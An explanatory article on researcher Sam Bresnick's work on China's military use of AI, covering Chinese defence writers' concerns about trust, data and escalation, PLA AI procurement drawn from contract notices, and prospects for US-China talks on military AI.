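# Sam Bresnick on China's military use of AI and US-China technology competition

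## Who Sam Bresnick is and what he studies

Sam Bresnick studies how China's armed forces hope to use artificial intelligence, how they buy it, and how much American technology companies depend on China and Taiwan. He is a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University in Washington. In most of his published work, he asks how well China can turn AI into military power and what the United States should do about it.

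China's military publishes little about how it plans to fight and less about which of its systems work, so Bresnick reads what Chinese writers and officials publish for other purposes, such as articles in defence journals and public notices about military contracts. To study American companies, he has also used data about their investments, laboratories, data centres and suppliers. He did much of this work with co-authors, most often his CSET colleague Cole McFaul.

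### Career

According to his CSET staff page, *Sam Bresnick*, Bresnick earned his first degree in comparative literature at Brown University, taught in Chiang Mai, Thailand, and worked as a journalist in Colombo, Sri Lanka. He also has a master's degree in Asian Studies from Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Before joining CSET, he was a senior research analyst at Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he worked on US-China relations, Chinese foreign policy and East Asian security.

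As of late 2026, Bresnick is a research fellow and Andrew W. Marshall Fellow at CSET, and is also studying for a law degree at Georgetown. The Andrew W. Marshall Foundation, which funds work on long-range strategic questions, awarded the 2025–2027 fellowship jointly to him and McFaul. Marshall spent four decades running the Pentagon office that compares American military strength with that of rivals. Igor Mikolic-Torreira, then CSET's director of analysis, said the pair's sources ranged "from academic writings to administrative and contractual data".

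On 19 November 2024, Bresnick testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law at a hearing on Chinese cybersecurity threats and large technology companies. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024), is about the national security risks of American technology companies' ties to China.

CSET opened in January 2019 as part of the Walsh School. Helen Toner, who helped found it and now directs it, wrote in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the plan from the beginning was to combine data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical knowledge in one team. The centre also translates foreign documents on AI into English, according to CSET's *Who We Are*. Bresnick's later work would be hard to do without that mix of skills, because sorting thousands of Chinese contract notices takes programmers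 as well as people who read Chinese. One of his co-authors on that project, Daniel Chou, is listed as a data scientist in CSET's *Our Team*.

CSET describes itself as non-partisan and independent of its funders. Those funders include American technology companies, which are one of Bresnick's subjects. In 2025 Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave at least $1 million. Apple gave between $15,000 and $99,999. Nvidia, which makes the AI chips whose sale to China Bresnick writes about, gave less than $15,000.

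### The PLA and its three stages of modernization

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces as a whole, despite the word "army" in its name. It answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, divides it into an army, a navy, an air force and a rocket force. The PLA also has separate forces for space, cyber operations and information networks, which it created in 2024 by splitting up the Strategic Support Force.

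*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes the three stages into which Chinese planners divide the modernization of this force. Mechanization gives the troops modern vehicles, ships, aircraft and guns. Informatization uses information technology to improve command, guide precision strikes and operate in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization, the newest stage, means building AI and related technologies into warfare. The English word is a little misleading, since it refers to making things smart and has nothing to do with spying.

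For anti-ship missiles, for example, mechanization means putting the missiles on trucks, and informatization means connecting the trucks to a drone or satellite that has spotted a ship. Under intelligentization, software would pick the warship out of the images, tell it apart from the merchant vessels around it and suggest which battery should fire.

The PLA is working on all of these stages at once. In his speech to the Party's 19th Congress in 2017, Xi told it to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and he also called on it to speed up intelligentization. China's 2019 defence white paper mentions intelligentization, and the 14th Five-Year Plan directed the military to develop all three together, and faster. The longer-range goal is a "world-class" force by the middle of the century.

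AI appeals to China's military partly because a new technology might give it a fresh start in its competition with the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". The phrase comes from racing, where a car that can't pass on a straight may be able to pass on a curve.

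Bresnick notes that the definitions of informatization and intelligentization remain deliberately vague. This makes China's progress harder to measure, because analysts must decide which articles and purchases are about AI, and a looser rule will make the effort look bigger.

### Systems warfare and decision support

The PLA's concept of systems warfare helps explain its interest in AI. Under this concept, war is a fight between two networks, each made up of sensors that find targets, communications links that carry the data, command posts that make decisions, and weapons that strike. The side whose parts work best together wins, and it can win by paralysing the enemy's network, for example by blinding its radars or cutting its links, without having to sink every ship. Bresnick describes AI-enabled systems warfare as a key operational concept that the PLA believes would help it win future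 wars.

AI could in principle improve every step in such a chain, from recognizing an object in a radar image to steering a drone that has lost contact with its operator. It also makes failures more serious for the PLA, because a military that fights as a single network depends on good data and reliable connections, and a fault in one place can spread.

Much of the hoped-for gain from military AI is in decision-making. An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather and interpret information and suggest options to commanders. It might merge reports from satellites, ships and drones into one picture, estimate what the enemy will do next and rank the possible responses. Strategists often describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, called the "OODA loop", in which the side that completes the cycle faster keeps the other off balance. Chinese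 strategists expect AI to shorten that loop.

With a decision support system, unlike an autonomous weapon, a person still makes the choice. How much this protects against error depends on the time available. A commander who has an hour can check the software's reasoning against other reports, but one who has thirty seconds can do little except accept or refuse the suggestion. So the value of these systems to any military depends heavily on whether officers have good reason to trust them.

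### Military-civil fusion

Most of China's AI expertise sits in civilian companies and universities, and the PLA needs a way to use it. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence sectors so that the military can draw on civilian technology and competition. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration. Deng wanted state-owned defence companies to make civilian goods, such as motorcycles, and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. This would help the civilian economy and make the defence companies more efficient.

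President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion under its present name in 2007, and Xi then made it a pillar of his defence policy. Under Deng, defence companies were meant to help the civilian economy, but Xi wants the defence and civilian sectors to merge into what Chinese policy calls an "integrated national strategic system", which would strengthen the country's military, technology and economy together.

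The PLA should benefit in two ways. Closer ties let technology move from civilian laboratories and companies into military use. And if the government makes it easier for civilian companies to bid for defence contracts, the large state-owned groups that have long dominated the sector have to compete. McFaul and colleagues judge that the reforms of the past decade have had mixed success in promoting competition. If civilian companies are entering the sector, their names should appear in records of military contract awards.

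The phrase "military-civil fusion" caught on in Washington during Donald Trump's first presidency, when American officials often used it to explain what worried them about China. ChinaFile's *How Should the U.S. Respond to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy?* (2021), an exchange among specialists, links the policy to systems warfare and presents it as critical to China's chances in a "confrontation of systems". Chinese officials have lately used the term less, at least in public. McFaul and colleagues do not know why, but they see no change in the underlying goals. A researcher who searched recent Chinese documents only for the phrase would therefore miss a good part of the policy.

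### Why open sources, and how far they reach

The PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war or where exactly AI would fit in. But Chinese strategists and defence academics have published thousands of unofficial commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles on the subject. Most are in Chinese, and English-speaking analysts have read only a small part of them.

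Bresnick argues for using the journals because Chinese defence experts write in them for one another, in Chinese, to contribute to a debate among themselves. He thinks they are unlikely to deliberately mislead those readers about the state of the technology, and that their papers probably reflect real arguments inside China. This seems right, but people can also slant what they tell colleagues, and an engineer whose institute builds sensors has a reason to tell the military that its sensors need work.

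Bresnick acknowledges the limits of his sources. Authors outside the PLA may know little about secret programmes, while those inside it may be unable to publish everything they know. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. Censors can remove whole publications, which would skew any collection of articles without leaving a visible gap. He does not claim that the writers he cites influence the PLA's decisions.

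Other China specialists expect less from this material. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, argues that authoritative texts on PLA doctrine are becoming scarce or outdated, and that recent journal and newspaper articles are either vague about wartime use of new technology or full of political jargon. Competent analysts can draw different conclusions from such fragments, and weaker ones tend to assume that China thinks as they do. But Morris wants to know how the PLA would respond to a particular American move in a war, which only doctrine can really show. Bresnick asks the easier question of what Chinese experts regard as the obstacles, and a frank technical article can show this even if its author has never seen a war plan.

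Contract notices avoid some of the problems with opinions. An official who invites bids for software has to describe it well enough for a company to make an offer, and has little reason to describe something the PLA does not want. But researchers see only public notices, so any count drawn from them almost certainly understates what the PLA buys, and the most sensitive purchases are presumably the most likely to be missing. A signed contract also does not prove that the product arrived, that it works or that any unit uses it.

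Access may also be getting worse. On 8 February 2025 China's internet regulator issued rules that forbid people to publish military secrets, defence industry secrets and other undisclosed military material online. According to CNN, which Morris cites, the forbidden subjects include weapons tests, exercises and the undisclosed structure and capabilities of units. The Chinese documents behind Bresnick's main reports all date from 2020 to 2024, and it is not yet clear whether he or anyone else could gather as much from later years.

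### Main works, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Crowell and Bresnick, *Defending the Ultimate High Ground*, on China's efforts to make its satellite systems harder to disable and to launch satellites at short notice.
- February 2024: *Which Ties Will Bind?*, on American technology companies' ties to China and how these might affect their choices in a conflict.
- June 2024: Bresnick, *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, on the technical obstacles that Chinese defence writers see.
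- October 2024: McFaul, Dohmen and colleagues, *Fueling China’s Innovation*, on the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its place in the country's research system.
- November 2024: testimony to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee.
- December 2024: *The Obstacles to China’s AI Power*, an article in *Foreign Affairs* on China's military AI ambitions and the difficulties in their way.
- July 2025: *Big Tech in Taiwan*, on the ties of 17 American technology companies to the island.
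- September 2025: McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, on who wins the PLA's AI contracts.
- February 2026: *China's Military AI Wish List*, on what the PLA asks companies to build.
- March 2026: *China’s AI Arsenal*, an article in *Foreign Affairs* with Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul on AI in China's military modernization.
- June 2026: *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, an opinion piece for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, on AI chip exports.

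## What Chinese military writers fear about AI

Bresnick wrote *China's Military AI Roadblocks* because he kept hearing two claims in Washington that he thought had too little evidence: that China was catching up with the United States in military AI or had already passed it, and that China cared less about the risks.

Both claims had prominent backers. A former Pentagon software chief told the Financial Times in 2021 that the United States had already lost the AI fight to China. On the risks, Bresnick says his findings contradict the account of Chinese attitudes in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up. He asked people in government and business for their evidence and found their answers unsatisfying. Much of the case for a Chinese lead rested on doubtful figures for China's spending. On a podcast episode, *What China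 Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), he recalled an unsourced estimate of $100 billion a year that had circulated in Washington. CSET's work put China's AI spending closer to $10 billion.

So he spent about six months reading what Chinese defence experts write about the same two questions.

### How he chose the articles

The articles come from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database of millions of Chinese-language papers. Bresnick searched titles and abstracts from 2020 to 2022 for "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability" paired with either "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and for "weapon" paired with "artificial intelligence". (His appendix prints the Chinese word for deterrence where the one for nuclear weapons should be, which may be only a typo.) He found about 250 papers, read their titles and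 abstracts, kept the 130 relevant to military AI and read those in full.

Of the 130 papers, 59 discuss barriers to developing or fielding AI, and most of the report is about these 59. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 give no affiliation. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

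Many of these authors describe China's weaknesses openly. Others only recommend improvements, without naming a current shortcoming. Because criticizing the PLA is risky for them, Bresnick counts such a recommendation as a sign that the author sees a weakness. If an engineer at a missile institute writes that China should create standard datasets for testing AI-guided missiles, Bresnick infers that the existing ones are inadequate. This is a sensible way to read cautious writers, but it will sometimes lead him to see criticism where there is none, because engineers everywhere recommend better sensors even when they already have good ones.

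### Trust

AI is trustworthy when people have good reason to rely on it. They can explain its outputs and control what it does, and it works reliably, predictably and without serious bias, even when conditions change or an enemy interferes. Most authors who discuss AI's shortcomings doubt that existing systems are good enough for responsible and effective military use.

Their most frequent complaint is that AI decisions are hard to explain. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, and it is hard to tell from those values why it gave a particular answer. Engineers call this the black-box problem. A commander whose software labels a radar contact as a destroyer may have no way to find out why. Several writers expect that officers will not trust recommendations they can't check, in which case the PLA will have paid for systems that its soldiers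 use badly or not at all. Two papers warn against using such algorithms in nuclear command or early warning.

Some Chinese military writers also worry about deliberate deception through adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning model fail. For example, a pattern painted on a vehicle can make image-recognition software mistake the vehicle for something else. Others mention biased image recognition, false alarms, and software that cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

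Some of these concerns are dated. The Chinese writers describe AI as "weak", meaning that it can handle narrow tasks with clear boundaries but struggles with abstract concepts and independent reasoning. They were writing before large language models spread, and today's models do much of what the writers thought AI could not do. The black-box problem and adversarial inputs remain problems.

The endnotes also show that Bresnick relies heavily on a few papers. He lists 20 concerns about trust, and for five of them he cites the same article, by Zeng Zilin, about the US military's adoption of AI. Some of the fears that appear to be about Chinese systems may therefore be Chinese writers' views of American problems. Bresnick does say that some authors describe difficulties that all militaries face.

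### Data

The complaints about data are more specific to China. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy, discussing naval gunnery, report that the PLA still keeps some records on paper and seldom digitizes them, which introduces errors and prevents other units from training their own systems on the data. Others say the PLA keeps such poor track of its data that neither its own organizations nor its suppliers can find it. A unit that needs particular drone footage, for example, may be unable to find it even though another unit has it.

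The PLA also has little combat data, because China has not fought a war in more than four decades. Bresnick cites only one article for this point, by Li Bo-xia and colleagues, but it needs little more support. Some of the PLA's data comes from exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a system trained on them may behave differently in a war. Simulations are slow and expensive. Even a war would not entirely solve the problem, because data is hard to label correctly in the confusion of battle, when the enemy is trying to deceive. A picture of a burning vehicle is of little use for training software if nobody knows whether the vehicle was a tank or a decoy.

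The writers propose several ways around the shortage. The PLA could generate artificial data, or use transfer learning, in which a model first learns from many examples of a related problem and then needs only a few of the real one. It could build human knowledge into the software so that the software has less to learn from examples. Or it could hire commercial data companies, a form of military-civil fusion.

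The data is also hard to analyse because sensors and weapons produce large amounts of it in different formats. Some authors doubt that the PLA can combine radar, optical and sonar readings in real time, or that it has the computing power to do so. A few call for Chinese-made semiconductors, although nearly all the articles came out before the US export controls of October 2022.

### The other five problems

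The authors fear that an enemy could corrupt training data, tamper with algorithms or take over a system. They add that a military often can't know whether someone is already inside its networks. One article cites a 2011 cyberattack on U.S. drone operations at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to argue that even the most advanced forces are vulnerable.

The harshest criticism of China's sensors comes from the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance, who writes that China makes many kinds but that their quality is well below that of the best foreign ones. He wants the government to fund the industry, which may bias his account. Other authors report trouble detecting submarines and telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters. Some propose making up for poor quality by deploying very large numbers of sensors.

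Communications links often can't carry all the video that drones produce. Jamming can cut the links, and they barely work over long distances under water. A drone swarm is especially demanding because its drones must constantly exchange data. Many authors hope that 5G and networks that reorganize themselves after losing a member will help.

Chinese military writers say that standards for intelligent weapons are at an early stage, and one describes development as going on in "scattered and chaotic conditions". This is a serious problem for a force that wants to fight as a single network, because standards would allow equipment from different makers to work together.

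The PLA also lacks agreed procedures for testing. Tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Drones that will operate in a swarm must pass tests both individually and as a group.

Bresnick thinks data, sensors, standards and testing may be special problems for China, while the US military shares most of the others. Wars in recent decades have given American forces combat data and long practice with drones and satellites. But Bresnick did not systematically compare Chinese and American experts, and American officers also complain about standards.

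### Who the authors think is ahead

Most of the experts Bresnick reviewed believe that the United States leads in the military use of AI. He gives no count, and writes of a "majority" in the body of the report but only of "many" in its summary. Two authors at Tsinghua University, one of China's best, write that military AI in China is "still in its infancy" compared with other powers. Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement. He told McBrien and colleagues that some of the experts even see the gap widening.

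Each side worries that the other is winning. Bresnick remarked in the same interview that many American warnings come from defence AI start-ups that want the Pentagon to spend more. Chinese institutes also want funding, and claiming that the Americans are ahead is a good way to argue for it. The articles are evidence that Chinese experts don't feel confident of a lead, but readers can't tell from them which country is ahead. Bresnick thinks this is nearly impossible to establish, even with classified information. Stokes (2024), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, likewise described China's military uses of AI as "still shrouded in secrecy".

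### How AI could start or widen a war

In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), an article for the website Lawfare, Bresnick compares the experts' fears with older Chinese thinking about crises. Chinese military theorists have tended to see a crisis partly as an opportunity for a state to make political gains by controlling escalation skilfully. According to official PLA guidance from 2013, measured escalation can be useful. The theorists are fairly confident about controlling conventional crises but less confident about controlling nuclear ones.

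Bresnick thinks China's conduct reflects this confidence. China cut off military channels with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and its officials did not answer the US defence secretary's calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

The writers on AI doubt that anyone will be able to keep such control, partly because of speed. When software on both sides finds targets and proposes strikes within seconds, commanders have less time to learn whether the first shot was an accident and more reason to hand decisions to machines. An unreliable system may also raise a false alarm, and a human supervisor may fail to catch it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

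An autonomous weapon could also do something that nobody ordered and the enemy mistakes for a deliberate attack. Some writers fear that such actions could push the two sides toward "infinite escalation". Others expect countries to rush systems into service before testing them properly, for fear of falling behind.

The nuclear danger comes largely from cyberattacks. Some authors worry that an enemy could use cyber or autonomous weapons against nuclear forces or the networks that command them. A government that suspects intruders in its command network may fear it will soon be unable to retaliate, which gives it a reason to strike first. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites expect emerging technologies to harm strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in attacking first.

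Despite these fears, the writers still want the PLA to build military AI. They call it a "double-edged sword" but think it offers the best chance of winning a future war. Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its guidance on crises.

Bresnick writes in Lawfare that he reviewed "over 50" Chinese articles, but does not say whether they are the 59 from the earlier report. They are probably the same set or nearly so, because the numbers and subject fit and CSET describes the Lawfare piece as drawing on that report. Counting the two as independent findings would be a mistake.

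At least one Chinese expert has since voiced the same worry. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies described several ways AI in nuclear command systems would raise the risk of escalation, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that follows Chinese publications.

### How much weight the articles can bear

Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discuss barriers, so a majority of their writers does not represent a majority of Chinese defence experts. The other 71 relevant articles, more than half of the total, did not discuss such barriers.

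The search terms also favored papers about escalation, since anyone who writes about AI together with deterrence or strategic stability is likely to discuss it. The search would have missed papers on supply or maintenance that never mention weapons. But a scholar writing about AI and deterrence could still argue that AI makes deterrence more stable, for instance by giving earlier and clearer warning of an attack. Bresnick reports that almost every paper he reviewed on AI and escalation emphasized the danger instead, and the search terms alone don't explain that agreement.

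Bresnick warns about secrecy, censorship and the writers' unknown influence. He also warns that CNKI may not cover newer or more specialized journals well. But he thinks the journals are probably less censored than China's mass media.

Bresnick's findings count more against the Washington claim about risk than the one about who is ahead, on which he has only the opinions of people who may not know. He shows that people inside the Chinese defence establishment share many of the Pentagon's worries, which refutes the claim that nobody there cares. But the American worry is mostly about what the Chinese government will do, and a government can ignore its scholars. Bresnick accepts this, and told McBrien and colleagues that he found it believable that Chinese officials had not taken AI risks very seriously in talks, perhaps because Beijing did not want to restrict itself while trying to catch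 up.

### Political and organizational obstacles

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* is about technology, and Bresnick deliberately left out what the Chinese writers say about personnel and operational concepts. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he questions whether the PLA has enough people with the technical skills to create first-rate AI systems. He also suggests that its centralized decision-making may keep it from getting the full benefit of decision support software. Such software can save a junior commander several minutes, but that doesn't help if he must then wait an hour for permission from above.

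In his December 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Obstacles to China's AI Power*, Bresnick argues that China's leaders see military AI as essential to matching or surpassing the United States and are investing heavily in it to improve decisions, precision and the use of resources. CSET sums up his conclusion as "significant challenges remain".

According to *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study from the National Bureau of Asian Research, PLA researchers regard AI-enabled battlefield command as important but distant. The obstacles they see include political risk, a lack of talent, bias, unreliable systems and poor data.

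Centralized politics may also encourage the PLA to adopt AI. A 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, links Xi's purges of senior officers to the military's embrace of AI. It draws on about 57,000 articles from the PLA's official newspaper that deal with AI, command or Party control. In this reading, Xi does not fully trust his commanders' competence and hopes that machines will make up for it. If so, the distrust that slows down officers in the field could lead those at the top to buy AI faster, whatever the journal writers think of its reliability.

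### The case for talks

Bresnick concludes from the shared fears that the United States and China should talk about military AI. Their governments held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which Bresnick called a step in the right direction despite the tensions it revealed. He did not expect binding agreements on military uses, but he proposed that the two sides discuss limits on AI in nuclear command, standards for testing military AI, and confidence-building measures, such as sharing information, to make each side less likely to misread the other.

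In the Lawfare article, he added that American officials could use the talks to find out whether their Chinese counterparts share the scholars' fears. He also thought unofficial meetings between the two countries' military AI and nuclear experts could be useful. When McBrien asked whether he was really hopeful, Bresnick wasn't sure, but he thought the issues were too important for the two governments not to try.

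Xi and President Joe Biden soon addressed one of his topics. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, as Shanahan (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The agreement covers the most frightening case but leaves out most of the risks the Chinese writers describe. A human could still decide to launch because of a false warning from a machine, or in a crisis that an autonomous weapon started.

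Progress since then has been slow. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue, but the United States did not at first issue a similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The two governments launched the dialogue at their leaders' next summit, in Washington on 24 September, but left their disputes over Taiwan and technology unresolved, as ChinaFile reported in *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The five specialists who assessed that meeting in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), including Bresnick, were divided. Whether the dialogue reduces the dangers he found in the Chinese journals depends largely on whether it covers military systems.

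## What the Chinese military is buying, and from whom

The PLA is buying AI despite the problems that Chinese defence writers describe. Bresnick and his CSET colleagues wrote two reports using thousands of its public procurement notices from 2023 and 2024, one on who wins the contracts and one on what the PLA asks for.

The reports draw on different documents. In a request for proposal, a PLA unit describes a product it wants and invites bids, but the request doesn't show whether any company managed to build it. An award notice names the winning company and usually the price, but has less detail about the product.

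### Finding the AI contracts

Only a small fraction of the PLA's notices concern AI. To find them, McFaul and colleagues searched for a long list of Chinese terms, such as those for "neural network", "target recognition" and "swarm". They then checked the project titles against a second list of keywords and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, compare each notice with a written definition of "AI-related". They accepted the answer when the two methods agreed and had a person decide when they didn't. They also used the model to extract the winners, bidders and prices, and checked a sample by hand.

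Their broad definition covers anything that may involve AI software, hardware that may run or enable such software, and collecting, processing or labelling data, but it excludes medical systems. The second keyword list includes the Chinese words for "data", "server", "simulation" and "analysis". A purchase of servers would therefore pass the keyword test, and the language model might well classify it as AI-related because servers can enable AI. So some of the "AI-related" contracts are probably for fairly ordinary computing.

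### Who wins the contracts

The search produced 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. In these notices, 3,789 organizations appear as bidders, and 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations, then studied the 338 organizations that had won at least two.

The 338 organizations are state-owned enterprises, research institutions (mostly universities) or "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not themselves report being owned by the state. Those that won the most contracts are longtime partners of the PLA. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of radars and other military electronics, won 90. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA, together won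 114.

Nontraditional vendors make up 243 of the 338 organizations and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Whether they are the PLA's main AI suppliers depends on whether one goes by the number of contracts or their total value.

| | Organizations | Contracts | Total value, where known | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
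| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The figure of 410 contracts for state-owned firms is an estimate. Dividing the total value of their contracts by the average value gives 325 contracts with a known price, and about a fifth of their contracts have no known price. On these numbers, nontraditional vendors won almost half of the contracts but only 26% of the money. State-owned firms won about a quarter of the contracts but 63% of the money, because their average contract was more than four times as large as that of nontraditional vendors.

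More than half of the state-owned firms' money went to their own research institutes. One of these, CETC's Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, won a contract for a big-data system worth $5.1 million, as much as 30 average contracts won by nontraditional vendors.

The smaller companies may have good reasons to take small jobs. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract may get access to contracts the PLA never advertises, where margins can be higher than in the civilian market. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and improve their reputations.

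### How nontraditional are they?

Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and many are small. The study includes 214 firms with less than $10 million in registered capital (the money that shareholders have committed to invest), and all but six of them are nontraditional vendors.

iFlytek Digital won the most contracts among them, with 20, including one for software that processes and translates speech and another for a decision support system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build China's surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. In 2019 the US government put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary in 2021, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership were iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues still class iFlytek Digital as nontraditional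 because it does not report being owned by a state firm or research institution.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker with six AI-related contracts, is closer to what Beijing wants from military-civil fusion. The PLA used to buy complete weapons systems only from state-owned companies, but Tengden sold its TB-001 combat drone to the Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Yet Tengden's founder previously helped design two fighter jets at a state-owned aircraft institute, and two regional governments have invested heavily in the company.

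Both companies show how weak the label "nontraditional" is. McFaul and colleagues rely on what companies publish about themselves, and acknowledge that many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state. They took the term from an American defence advisory board, which uses it for companies that do not usually work in defence. Under the researchers' rule, a private company that has sold to the PLA for twenty years would also be nontraditional. At least one of the vendors, Xi'an Lyncon, advertises military drones. The 243 firms are therefore evidence that the PLA buys from companies outside the openly state-owned groups, but not that all these companies started in civilian business.

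### Is there more competition?

McFaul and colleagues found that nontraditional vendors won 764 of the 1,254 contracts they bid on, or 61%. Research institutions won the same share of theirs, and state-owned firms won 63%. The researchers think these similar rates challenge the idea that state-owned firms face little competition, at least for contracts like these.

The rates are poor evidence for this, because award notices list only the three most competitive bids. If a company bids for ten contracts, wins one and comes fifth in the other nine, the notices will show one bid and one win, a success rate of 100%. McFaul and colleagues warn that the bid data is incomplete. The comparison also appears to cover only the 338 organizations that had won at least twice, which leaves out more than 2,000 bidders that never won. Some of the notices are for sole-source purchases, in which the PLA deals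 with only one supplier.

The sums are also small. The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. These contracts make up about 0.1 percent of that spending. State-owned firms are still protected from competition for major weapons, where most of the equipment money presumably goes.

The PLA seems to be buying more. It published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16% rise, but it is 20%. The value of the awards rose 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The comparison covers only these eight months because some notices from early 2023 are missing. The rise could also mean only that the PLA published a larger share of its contracts in 2024.

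This evidence cannot show how well China has integrated its civilian and defence sectors without a comparable count for earlier years or for another country, such as the United States. CSET researchers had earlier analysed 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020, but they used a different search and definition, so the two totals are not comparable. McFaul and colleagues conclude only that Beijing's efforts to broaden its supplier base "may be yielding results", and they do not know whether military-civil fusion is the cause. Bresnick and McFaul made a stronger claim the following month in a *Foreign Policy* article, which CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025) describes as being about how China is "rapidly integrating" civilian innovation into its military.

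*China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes a newer policy of Xi's, "national strategic integration", which is broader than military-civil fusion and extends to the most strategic parts of the economy. Very little about it is public, so contract notices may remain one of the few ways to see whether such policies have any effect.

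### What the PLA asks for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used the same method for the second report, *China's Military AI Wish List*, collecting more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and chips for later papers. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

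Many requests are for decision support. Some PLA units want software that gathers news, social media posts and business data from around the world and predicts unrest or political tension. Others want help in battle, including one that asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

The PLA wants to track ships at sea by combining data from different sensors, and to pick out submarines in sonar recordings. Picking out submarines requires knowing what the ocean normally sounds like, so the PLA also asks for models of underwater noise, temperature and salinity. Probasco and colleagues assume these models have a military purpose because the PLA is the customer, though oceanographers want such models too. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan.

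For space operations, the PLA seeks algorithms that calculate a satellite's orbit and detect changes in it. These requests are shorter and harder to interpret. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object that a sensor detects, and an "algorithm" for tracking a satellite may use ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI. Probasco and colleagues included the doubtful cases.

One unit wanted a deepfake system that could replace people's faces in videos and included a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted software to detect such fakes. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

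The surveillance requests are mostly for guarding bases and perhaps for watching the PLA's own soldiers. One was for more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another was for a tool to search phones for signs of gambling, including records from the payment services WeChat and Alipay.

Most of the budgets are small, and many requests give the contractor only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. This approach would let it learn quickly. But many requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies.

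Readers have to take much of this on trust. The requests are no longer online, and because the documents are sensitive, the authors do not cite them individually, though they invite questions about them. They also give no totals for each type of system, since many requests are too vague or cover several uses. Their claim that the PLA has a "persistent focus" on the sea is an impression from reading the documents. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not show how often the PLA gets what it wants, because the larger collection includes early announcements of intent as well as open tenders, and one project may have produced several documents.

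### Software for distrusted officers

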